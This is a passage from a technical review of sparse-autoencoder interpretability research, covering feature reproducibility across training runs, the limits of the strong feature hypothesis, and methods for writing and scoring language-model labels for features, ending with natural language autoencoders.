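Probing also doesn't penalize a feature for firing weakly on thousands of inputs outside the concept, because the classifier can set a separate threshold for each feature. An F1 score that treats any activation as a positive prediction would count all those inputs as false positives.

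## Whether the categories belong to the model or to the method

Each score in the previous section applies to one autoencoder. If training another one on the same activations gave different features, a poor match with human concepts might reflect the autoencoder more than the model. Researchers have checked this by retraining the autoencoder, changing the number of features, and replacing the model with an untrained one.

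### Training twice from different random starts

An autoencoder's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both had about 33,000 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed.

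The same feature can end up at a different place in each autoencoder's list, so they used the Hungarian algorithm to pair features whose directions had a high cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They paired the features once by their encoder directions, which determine when a feature fires, and once by their decoder directions, which features add to the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

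Only 42% of the features passed. In a larger autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% passed. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's features had no counterpart in any other run. Some of these unmatched features had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in another run fired on fragments of words, often in other languages. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

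Earlier, however, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had reported in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that changing the random seed had little effect on their training runs. Their autoencoders had fewer features and used a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between seeds in autoencoders with a sparsity penalty than in Top-K autoencoders.

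Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reply that suitable design choices can make features much more consistent. They report a score of 0.80 for Top-K autoencoders on a language model. But this score is an average over pairs of features. If 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest 0.38, the average would still be 0.80, even though 30% of the features had no real counterpart. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to.

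### Which features come back

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 Top-K autoencoders on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. They compared only decoder directions, so their figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training lowered the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

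Removing unstable features also did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the team removed four times as many to make up for their firing less often. A language model's descriptions of unstable features contained the word "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. Much of what changes between runs therefore seems to concern spelling and punctuation.

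The design of the autoencoder makes a large difference:

| Autoencoder for GPT-2 | Variation explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty, 62 active per token | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Top-K, 32 active | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| Top-K, 64 active | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Top-K, 80 active | 90% | 50% | 12% |

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found an even sharper drop in Pythia-70M. With 64 active features, 64% of features reappeared in both of the other runs. With 256, only 3% did, partly because most features had almost stopped firing. The researchers could also predict fairly well from a single run which features would reappear. The best predictor was how close a feature's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours. Crowded features were the most reproducible, although the researchers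 had expected isolated ones to be.

In a crowded region, a feature might pass the test by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing the tokens on which matched features fire. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best matches and at most 0.03 for the second-best, so most matches seem genuine.

An autoencoder's low reconstruction error doesn't show that its features will reappear in another autoencoder. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a full version trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one type reconstructed activations almost as well as the full version, but only 2% of its features closely matched the full version's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

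### Larger dictionaries and features made of features

Researchers also choose the number of features, or dictionary size, before training. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether any size gives a complete list of basic features. They compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features and found that 657 features in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller autoencoder tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information.

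Other features in the larger dictionary were finer versions of features in the smaller one, or blends of several. Leask and colleagues explain the blends with a model that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary of six features needs two to describe a blue square, one for the colour and one for the shape. A dictionary of nine can have a feature for every combination, so one is enough to describe a blue square. Training rewards having few active features, so it favours the dictionary of nine, much as it favours absorption. Someone reading the larger dictionary might then mistake "blue square" for one of the model's basic categories.

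To look for such blends, the team trained a second autoencoder to rebuild each of a large autoencoder's 49,152 feature directions from about four of 2,304 parts. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

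The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, however. There is also no particular reason to treat the parts as basic, since the researchers chose the size of the second dictionary too. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. They tested only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

### A model that has learned nothing

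In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the team tested how well the labels predicted where the features activate.

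For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. They fell nearly to chance only in a control that gave every token a new random input vector each time it occurred, which destroyed the structure of the text. But the trained versions of the smaller models scored better than the random ones.

A random network can produce features with good labels because the text already has structure. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where z lists the few properties that are present and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by random weights W gives

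Wx = (WD)z

The list z is unchanged, and each property has a new direction. An autoencoder may then find the properties, although the network has learned nothing about them. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplications. Heap and colleagues found that these steps may even make the activations sparser in small artificial examples, but the researchers do not determine which explanation applies to Pythia.

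But the features in random models tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while those in trained models covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average label score cannot show that autoencoders learn something extra from a trained model, but they stress that they are not claiming autoencoders learn nothing extra.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the control on GPT-2. Features of the random model could again have high label scores, but very few were reproducible. A category's reproducibility is therefore better evidence that the model's training shaped it than a good label is.

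### The shapes an encoder can find

Standard features have flat boundaries, so they can miss categories of other shapes. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested this on artificial two-dimensional clusters. The best standard features had an F1 of 1 for a cluster far from the centre, but no more than 0.5 for one near the centre.

Top-K features divide the space mainly by angle, and the same number are active for every input, which is a problem when some concepts vary in more ways than others. In an experiment with five synthetic clusters that varied along 6 to 126 dimensions, Top-K autoencoders explained 80% of the variation within a cluster only when they had more active features than the cluster had dimensions.

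The team also built an alternative called SpaDE. Each feature has a prototype, which is a point in activation space, and its score is the negative of the input's squared distance from that point, times a constant. SpaDE then adds the same amount to every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the final values sum to 1. With squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 3 and a constant of 1, the scores are −0.1, −0.5 and −3. Adding 0.8 to each gives final values of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. A feature is therefore active when the input is near its prototype, and the number of active features can vary.

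SpaDE had an F1 of 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. On activations from DINOv2, it matched a few of ten classes of photograph perfectly, including French horns and gas pumps. But these classes don't overlap, which suits a method so similar to clustering. Hindupur and colleagues don't recommend SpaDE for every purpose, and doubt that any single design would suit all data. When a standard autoencoder has no feature for a concept, the model may still treat that concept as a category.

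### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts are continuous. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a loop and colours on a curved surface, with hue running around it. They call these shapes manifolds and ask how an autoencoder made of straight directions represents them.

Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0° and Tuesday at about 51°. Three features with directions 120° apart are enough to rebuild them all. Monday needs only the first. Tuesday is 1.07 times the first plus 0.90 times the second. The three features then fire on these days:

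| Run 1 | Fires on | Run 2 | Fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Saturday to Wednesday | 60° | Sunday to Thursday |
| 120° | Tuesday to Friday | 180° | Wednesday to Saturday |
| 240° | Thursday to Sunday | 300° | Friday to Tuesday |

Run 2 uses the same arrangement rotated by 60°. It reconstructs each day of the week just as well, but each of its directions is 60° from the nearest one in Run 1, a cosine similarity of 0.5. By the usual threshold of 0.7, the two runs share no features, although both describe the same circle. "Day of the week" is a good name for the circle, but none of the six features has a good name.

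A larger dictionary could have one feature for each day, and each feature could be accurately named after its day. Tuesday would then need a single feature with a value of 1, whereas the three-feature version needs two features whose values total 1.98, so a sparsity penalty favours seven features if the dictionary has room for them. Hue, however, has no natural number of divisions, and where "red" ends would depend partly on the size of the dictionary.

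Bhalla and colleagues say that an autoencoder captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of features covers all of it. It tiles the manifold if different features cover different parts, either with little overlap (shattering) or with many redundant features (dilution). The autoencoders they trained on Llama mostly showed dilution, and needed many more features than the manifolds had dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some fired on years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

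They suggest that tiling explains why features change between runs, since many tilings are equally good. Gerasimov and colleagues found some support for this. In artificial data where 20 of 100 directions lay in one plane, features for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the others nearly always did. In GPT-2, unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region. But that region took up about 60% of the available dimensions, far more than a single plane would. It might consist of many small manifolds, but the measurement doesn't show this, and the team doesn't claim that tiling explains every unstable feature.

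If tiling is common, people may need to name groups of features instead of single ones. Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups of features that fire together more or less often than chance would predict. They recovered known manifolds for colour and temperature, and found another for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They consider the method unreliable and see it as a workaround until better autoencoders exist.

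### The giraffe argument

Even a category that appears in every run might not be one the model uses. Suppose a network draws animals on request. Its first half converts the request into fifty numbers for traits such as furriness, size and tail length. Its second half draws an animal from those numbers, without using the category "giraffe". If someone set the numbers to match a unicorn, it would draw one, even if no unicorn had appeared in training.

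A sparse autoencoder trained on the second half, using thousands of requests for different animals, can save on active features by having one for "giraffe", because giraffes all have similar numbers. With a larger dictionary, it might add "fat giraffe". These features would probably reappear with every seed, and their labels would be excellent. But the autoencoder would learn them because giraffes recur in the data, even though the network computes with furriness and size.

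The argument applies to any variables that are useful in many combinations. Temperature and volume are good for describing a gas because any temperature can occur with any volume, and both always have a value. An autoencoder is instead designed to find features that are usually zero.

Defenders of autoencoders answer that a language model, unlike the animal network, has thousands of tasks and does roughly one at a time, so the variables for drawing an animal are inactive while it translates Latin. Those variables are sparse over the whole dataset, even if all fifty are active together during their own task. A dictionary with limited space may also be more likely to store 50 attributes than 1,000 kinds of animal. This defence is reasonable, but the argument about space gets weaker as dictionaries grow, and the blends that Leask and colleagues found suggest that larger dictionaries do start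 to store combinations.

The giraffe argument is one of several objections to the strong feature hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that a model's whole computation consists of operations on directions in activation space, and that people can understand each direction on its own. If so, a large enough dictionary of these directions would completely describe the model, and we could check it for dangerous features. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that models represent many concepts as directions, but the strong hypothesis doesn't follow from it.

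A model might keep a counter of how many times it has repeated an internal step. The counter could have its own direction, but no description of the input would explain it. A model might also follow a rule without representing it anywhere, as a chess program can move knights correctly without a feature for how knights move. We can also know that a model has a feature for Arabic without knowing whether it recognises the alphabet or the grammar.

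### Testing whether the model uses a category

In the giraffe case, changing the feature and watching the output would not show whether the network uses the category. Adding the "giraffe" direction changes height, neck length and pattern all at once, so the network would draw a giraffe either way. The removal experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues have the same problem. They show that stable features carry information that GPT-2 needs, but not that GPT-2 divides the information up in the same way.

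A better test would change one attribute at a time. If the network computes with attributes, raising furriness should produce a furry giraffe, and the same change should work on an animal the network has never seen. We could also hold all fifty attributes fixed and change whatever is left of the giraffe direction. The network should respond to that only if it uses "giraffe" as a separate category.

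Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. They had similar results with colours and temperatures. This shows that activations between the named values affect the output, but a model with two separate categories could also shift smoothly from one answer to the other as the mixture changed. A path from cold to hot that produced "warm" on the way would be harder to explain with two separate categories.

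Chanin and colleagues' spelling experiment comes closest to the test the giraffe argument requires. They separated the "starts with S" part of the feature for "short" from the rest and showed that the model's answer depended on the letter, which the autoencoder had stored in the feature for the word. The studies of seeds, dictionary sizes and random models did not separate features into parts and test how those parts affect the model's behaviour. They can therefore show that a category is reproducible or depends on training, but not that the model uses it in its computation.

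## Labels written by language models and how they are scored

An autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of features, far too many for people to label by hand. Researchers therefore have language models write the labels, and usually have language models check them too. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard method in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, for which GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. It has three steps:

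1. Run the model on a large body of text and record where the feature fires.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, some passages on which the feature fires strongly, and ask what they have in common.
3. Give a language model, the scorer, the label and some other passages. Have it predict where the feature fires, and compare its predictions with the record.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted this to sparse autoencoders. They recorded feature activations over 10 million tokens of web text and gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature. Brackets marked the tokens on which the feature fired, and numbers showed how strongly. They expected passages this short to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text. They estimated that labelling a million features would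 cost about $200, while scoring the labels by detection, one of the cheaper methods, would cost nearly $6,000.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues studied a feature that fires on "buffer" and some related words. Given the passages where the feature fired most strongly, the explainer model labeled it as standing for a buffer, "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another". There are three common ways to score such a label.

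In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's value on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Take an invented sentence:

| | Buffy | fans | wanted | a | safety | buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real value | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The scorer gets "buffer" right, misses "Buffy" and wrongly predicts that the feature will fire on "safety". The correlation is 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

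In detection, the scorer only predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages where the feature fires and 100 where it does not, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5. The buffer label scored 0.74. A label would get this score if, for example, it fitted 50 of the passages where the feature fires and 2 of those where it does not.

In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the label describes those tokens. The buffer label scored 0.80.

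These scores can differ widely for the same label. One feature's label described verbs that connect a subject to further details, often in formal writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised a marked "is needed" as such a verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, because most passages contain such a verb and the label doesn't specify which ones activate the feature. Another feature fires on certain web addresses. Its label scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, which requires the scorer to identify which part of the address activates the feature.

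Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well the labels of 81 features described passages. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Simulation costs at least five times as much as either of the others, which is partly why later work often uses detection and fuzzing.

### Where scores stand

In the first results, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of GPT-4's labels scored badly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had a label with a simulation score of at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting.

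Sparse autoencoders have done better. These are median scores from Paulo and colleagues:

| | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Labels assigned at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Autoencoder with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, the 32 most active neurons per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, about 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, about 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |

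Labels for the untrained autoencoder in the second row score only slightly better than chance. Labels could still score well in Heap and colleagues' control, where only the model was untrained.

A better explainer may not raise these scores much. Labels written by people and by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same median scores on fuzzing and detection as those written by Llama 3.1 70B. Labels written by people scored higher on simulation, at 0.36 compared with about 0.30 for the two models, but people labelled only 100 features.

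Later studies report similar or higher scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median scores of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports 91.4% for labels written by an AI agent called DAFI, but it uses a different measure and covers only 100 features.

Even scores with the same name can be hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in scores to pipeline choices. It reports detection as an AUC, while Paulo and colleagues report accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the scorer ranks a random firing passage above a random silent one.

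### Labels drawn from the strongest examples

The buffer label leaves out "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The feature also fires on these words, but less strongly, and they are missing from the passages with the highest values. When Paulo and colleagues chose passages from the feature's whole range of values instead, the explainer mentioned both the separating kind of buffer and these other words. The fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The second label is more accurate but, unlike the first, it describes something close to a string of letters rather than a concept.

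Weak examples can also hide a pattern. A second feature fires most strongly on descriptions of food, often leftovers. Given passages from the feature's whole activation range, the explainer wrote a vague label about prepositions, articles and words for possession. That label scored 0.54 on detection, while the label from the strongest passages scored 0.89.

Over more than 500 features, sampling from the whole range was slightly better, with a median fuzzing score of 0.76 or 0.77 compared with 0.73. The difference is larger for passages on which features fire weakly. Testing only passages on which they fire strongly won't reveal it, because the label and the test share the same bias. In the multilingual study, features often fired most strongly in one or a few languages. The explainer's labels described those languages and didn't cover weaker firing in others.

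### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Leo Gao, one of Bills's co-authors, found a "don't stop" neuron during the original project and was the first to notice that GPT-4's labels tended to be too broad.

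Detection penalises these two errors very differently. Suppose the feature fires on 10 of 10,000 passages, five with "don't" and five with "won't", and another 100 passages contain "stop" in other contexts. The broad label fits all the firing passages and about 1% of the silent ones, while the narrow label fits half the firing passages and none of the silent ones.

| Label | Detection, equal numbers of firing and silent passages | F1 over all 10,000 |
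|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" | 0.995 | 0.17 |
| "'stop' after 'don't'" | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The broad label scores almost perfectly on detection, although more than 90% of the passages it covers don't activate the feature. Anyone who used the feature to monitor for the word "stop" would miss those passages. Paulo and colleagues recognise this problem. Most features activate in less than 0.1% of the text, so randomly chosen passages that don't activate a feature rarely contain anything that resembles its concept. The researchers suggest taking the non-activating passages from texts that activate similar features.

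A label can also be accurate but too broad to say which feature it belongs to. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) measures this by how much a label narrows down the choice among N features:

information = log₂ N − Σ (n/N) log₂ n

The sum runs over the different labels, and n is the number of features that share each one. Identifying one of eight features takes 3 bits. If four of the eight have the label "legal text" and the others each have a label of their own, the labels provide 3 − (4/8) × 2 = 2 bits on average. All four "legal text" features may fire only on legal text, so each would do well on detection. But if a larger autoencoder has split the concept into contracts, statutes, court rulings and patents, the labels don't show the split.

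### One label for a feature with several meanings

With the standard prompt, the explainer writes one description of a feature, even if the feature is polysemantic. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) have it write five. PRISM takes about 1,000 passages from the 1% on which the feature is most active, uses k-means to group them by meaning into five clusters, and has the explainer label each cluster separately. If the five labels are similar, the feature probably has one meaning.

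To score a label, a language model writes ten texts that fit it, and the researchers compare the feature's values on these with its values on 1,000 random texts. The score is again an AUC, here the probability that a text written for the label activates the feature more than a random text does:

| | One label, older method | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
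| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma autoencoder features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

For neurons, the best of PRISM's five labels scores much higher than the older method's single label, but the average PRISM label scores no higher. Because PRISM has five chances to find a good label and the older method has one, a fairer test would give both methods five. The score also cannot be used to tell whether the five labels together cover everything that activates the feature, since it uses only texts written to fit one label at a time. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that scores based on generated texts favour labels that are too specific, and dividing a feature's passages into five groups is likely to produce such labels.

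Extra labels brought no gain for autoencoder features, perhaps because these features have fewer meanings to separate. The five labels for features of the Gemma autoencoder were the most alike of any tested. In a small study, seven people rated how well the labels for eight features fitted together, and their ratings broadly agreed with PRISM's measure of similarity. For one GPT-2 XL neuron with varied labels, the human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38, on a scale where 1 means a single meaning.

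The number of meanings per neuron depends on the method. PRISM always produces five. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write a long description and another to break it into separate conditions, then clusters the conditions. This gave about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but only two or three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The difference could come from the models or from how the explainer describes their neurons.

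### Scores that bad labels also pass

Oikarinen and colleagues asked whether the scores themselves can tell a good label from a bad one. They took units of image and language models, together with the concept that fits each one best, and damaged the concept in two ways. In the missing labels test, they removed half of the concept's members at random. In the extra labels test, they added randomly chosen inputs until the concept was twice its original size, so half of its members had nothing to do with the unit. A reliable score should fall both times. These are the shares of units for which it did, in per cent:

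| Score | Half the members removed | Random members added |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 94 | 100 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99 | 100 |
| Correlation, half strongest and half random inputs | 88 | 60 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99 | 54 |
| AUC | 95 | 59 |
| Share of the strongest inputs that fit the label | 99 | 0 |

Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests: F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. The others failed mostly because units fire rarely. When a unit is inactive on nearly all inputs, a few errors hardly change the score.

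Researchers measure the score in the last row of the table when they show people a feature's top examples and ask whether the label fits. Adding random members cannot lower this score, because the label still fits every example. The third row is the version of simulation that Bills and colleagues used, and its mixture of inputs makes it unreliable. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for some GPT-4 labels that had very high simulation scores. Detection effectively estimates balanced accuracy when it uses equal numbers of passages where the feature fires and passages where it doesn't, so it should have the same weakness as balanced accuracy.

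Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units whose function they already knew, such as the output neuron for a class of photographs. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation over all inputs got 0.88, and the version that used half strongly activating inputs and half random ones got 0.66.

A scoring test may be solvable without the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 Small on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and labels. In 91% of the firing passages, the software had cropped the text so that the feature's strongest token was exactly in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

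The scorers don't seem to have used the shortcut, since they would have done better if they had. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, random labels scored no better than chance, so that scorer must have relied on the label. But a scorer trained on such data might well learn to ignore labels. When the passages were cut at random positions, the best rule based on position alone had a correlation of only 0.015 with the feature's real values. One scorer reached 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The study recommends publishing every score next to the best result that a rule can achieve without the label.

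### Looking for counterexamples

An explainer can correct a label that is too broad or too narrow by testing it on possible counterexamples. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 propose counterexamples to its own label, ran the neuron on them, and had GPT-4 revise the label based on the results, which raised the scores. For the label "the word 'stop'", a possible counterexample is "the bus stop". If the feature did not activate on that phrase, the explainer could narrow the label.

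NeuronScope uses a similar loop, in which the explainer receives its earlier labels with their scores and proposes a better one. The loop raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, compared with the same system without it. In an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, for example, the average rose from 0.600 to 0.663. Scores improved little after about five rounds.

DAFI's score of 91.4% is the harmonic mean of how much of the feature's firing the label covers and how well the label excludes cases outside the boundary. SAGE, an earlier agent that also proposes and tests labels, scored 78.3% on the same measure. A harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low, so a very broad label cannot score well. This makes the test more demanding than detection with random silent passages.

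### Labelling a feature by what it does

Some features have a clear effect on the output but no simple pattern in their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation. It fires wherever such a word is likely to come next, which is hard to describe from the passages alone, and its ordinary label scored only 0.6 on detection. They therefore also had a language model label each feature from the words that became more likely when they increased it. These output-based labels tended to be slightly better for features with poor fuzzing scores.

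Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret a feature by comparing its directions with those of tokens, without using passages or an explainer. A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final activation with a direction for every token in its vocabulary. Comparing a feature's direction with these same token directions shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. For one feature of Gemma 2 9B, the top ten include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", so the feature is easy to name. Similarly, comparing the direction that makes a feature fire with the model's input tokens shows which tokens activate it.

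The researchers count a feature as semantic if its top tokens are spelled alike, have similar directions and stand out from the rest of the vocabulary. On the output side, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed. This share depends on the thresholds, which they set at the median of one chosen layer. The pattern across layers is more robust. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features passed on the output side in the first layers, but more than half did in the last. On the input side, the pass rate was high in the first layers and then fell to almost nothing.

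Liu and Deng then found that, in 88–100% of pairs, removing a semantic feature changed its top token's score more than removing a comparable non-semantic feature did. This is stronger evidence than a detection score because it shows that the feature affects the output in the way its label implies.

A feature that fails the test may still have a human meaning. A feature for sarcasm, for example, need not favour any particular words. Other features may have a function that no description of text would capture. Liu and Deng found features that mainly affect attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information between tokens. Removing such a feature changed the attention from its token dozens to thousands of times more than removing a comparable feature did. A label based on passages would describe where such a feature fires but not its effect on attention.

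### Training a model to name directions

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a language model to name a feature from its direction alone. They give the model a fixed prompt and add the feature's direction to its activations at one layer:

h′ = h + αnv

Here h is the original activation, v is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the activations in that part of the prompt, and α, usually 0.2, sets the strength. The layers above then learn to output Neuronpedia's label for the feature. The layers below stay fixed, so the directions keep the meaning they had in the original model.

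After training on 48,000 examples, the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote labels that agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52–81% of new features, depending on the test set. Without training, its labels agreed for less than 3%. The 81% figure is for 200 features that had especially clear labels and were among those the autoencoder's training favours most. Agreement was much lower in late layers of small models, and was at most 11% in the last layer tested of the 1B model. The 27B model could also label features of a second autoencoder for the same layer without further training.

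A label can agree with Neuronpedia's and still be wrong. Neuronpedia's labels come from top examples, so a model trained on them could reproduce their faults. In a few cases the trained model's label was better than Neuronpedia's. Neuronpedia gives "lasting, enduring, eternal states" for a feature whose strongest token is always "forever", and the trained model wrote "forever". For another feature, it wrote "gu- prefix", which fits words as different as "guarana" and "Gucci". But Meng and colleagues selected these cases and did not measure how often the trained model is right when it disagrees with Neuronpedia.

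The model can also name combinations of features. When the researchers added a direction for river names to one for overflowing, it wrote "river overflow". This would be useful when a concept is split across several features, if it works for more than selected pairs. Natural language autoencoders extend the idea from single features to whole activations.

### Naming clusters

People faced the same problem with clusters of text long before sparse autoencoders. A topic model finds topics in a collection of documents, each with its own set of likely words. Researchers used to judge these models by how well they predicted unseen documents, and assumed that models that predicted better would find more meaningful topics. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested this assumption in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) with an intrusion test. They took five of the most likely words in a topic, added a word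 from another topic that was unlikely in the first, and asked people to find the intruder.

People can easily pick out "tulip" as the intruder among "judge", "trial", "lawyer", "verdict", "court" and "tulip". If they can't find the intruder, the topic probably has no clear theme, even if someone could invent a label for it. The study compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The kind that generally predicted unseen documents best produced the topics that people found least coherent. A model that fits the data better can therefore produce categories that are harder to name, and an autoencoder with lower reconstruction error won't necessarily have features that are easier to label. The intrusion test also needs no label, so it can measure whether a category makes sense to people separately from whether someone has described it well.

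Language models now name clusters of text much as they name features. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic built Clio, a system that shows what people use the company's Claude models for without analysts having to read private conversations. Claude first summarises each conversation. A second model turns the summaries into lists of numbers, and k-means groups them. Claude then reads summaries from each cluster, names and describes the cluster, and arranges the clusters into broader groups. As with the image captions in an earlier section, anything missing from the summaries cannot become a category.

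The Clio team measured its accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, because nobody knows the right clusters for real conversations. Clio recovered the topic for 94% of them, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is a good result for the whole process of summarising, clustering and naming, but the topics were named before the conversations were created. Real conversations can mix several purposes or fit no familiar topic, and for those the 94% gives little idea of how often Clio gives a fluent name to a cluster of conversations with little in common.

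## Methods that describe activations directly in words

Labelling features one at a time requires a list of features, and that list changes with the autoencoder's random seed and size. Two methods from 2026 don't need this list. A natural language autoencoder describes a whole activation in a few short passages, and the Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranking of words.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

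A sparse autoencoder compresses an activation into a few active features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, compress it into English text instead. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the language model under study:

- The describer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where one token would normally go. It writes four or five short passages.
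- The rebuilder reads only this text and tries to reproduce the activation.

Let h be the activation, scaled to length 1, z the text, and ĥ(z) the rebuilder's attempt. The describer's reward is

reward = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

A perfect reconstruction earns a reward of 0, and anything worse earns less. Reinforcement learning makes the describer more likely to write texts with high rewards, while the rebuilder learns to reproduce h from the describer's current texts. Anthropic's introduction for general readers, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that nobody can check a description directly because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. Anthropic therefore counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

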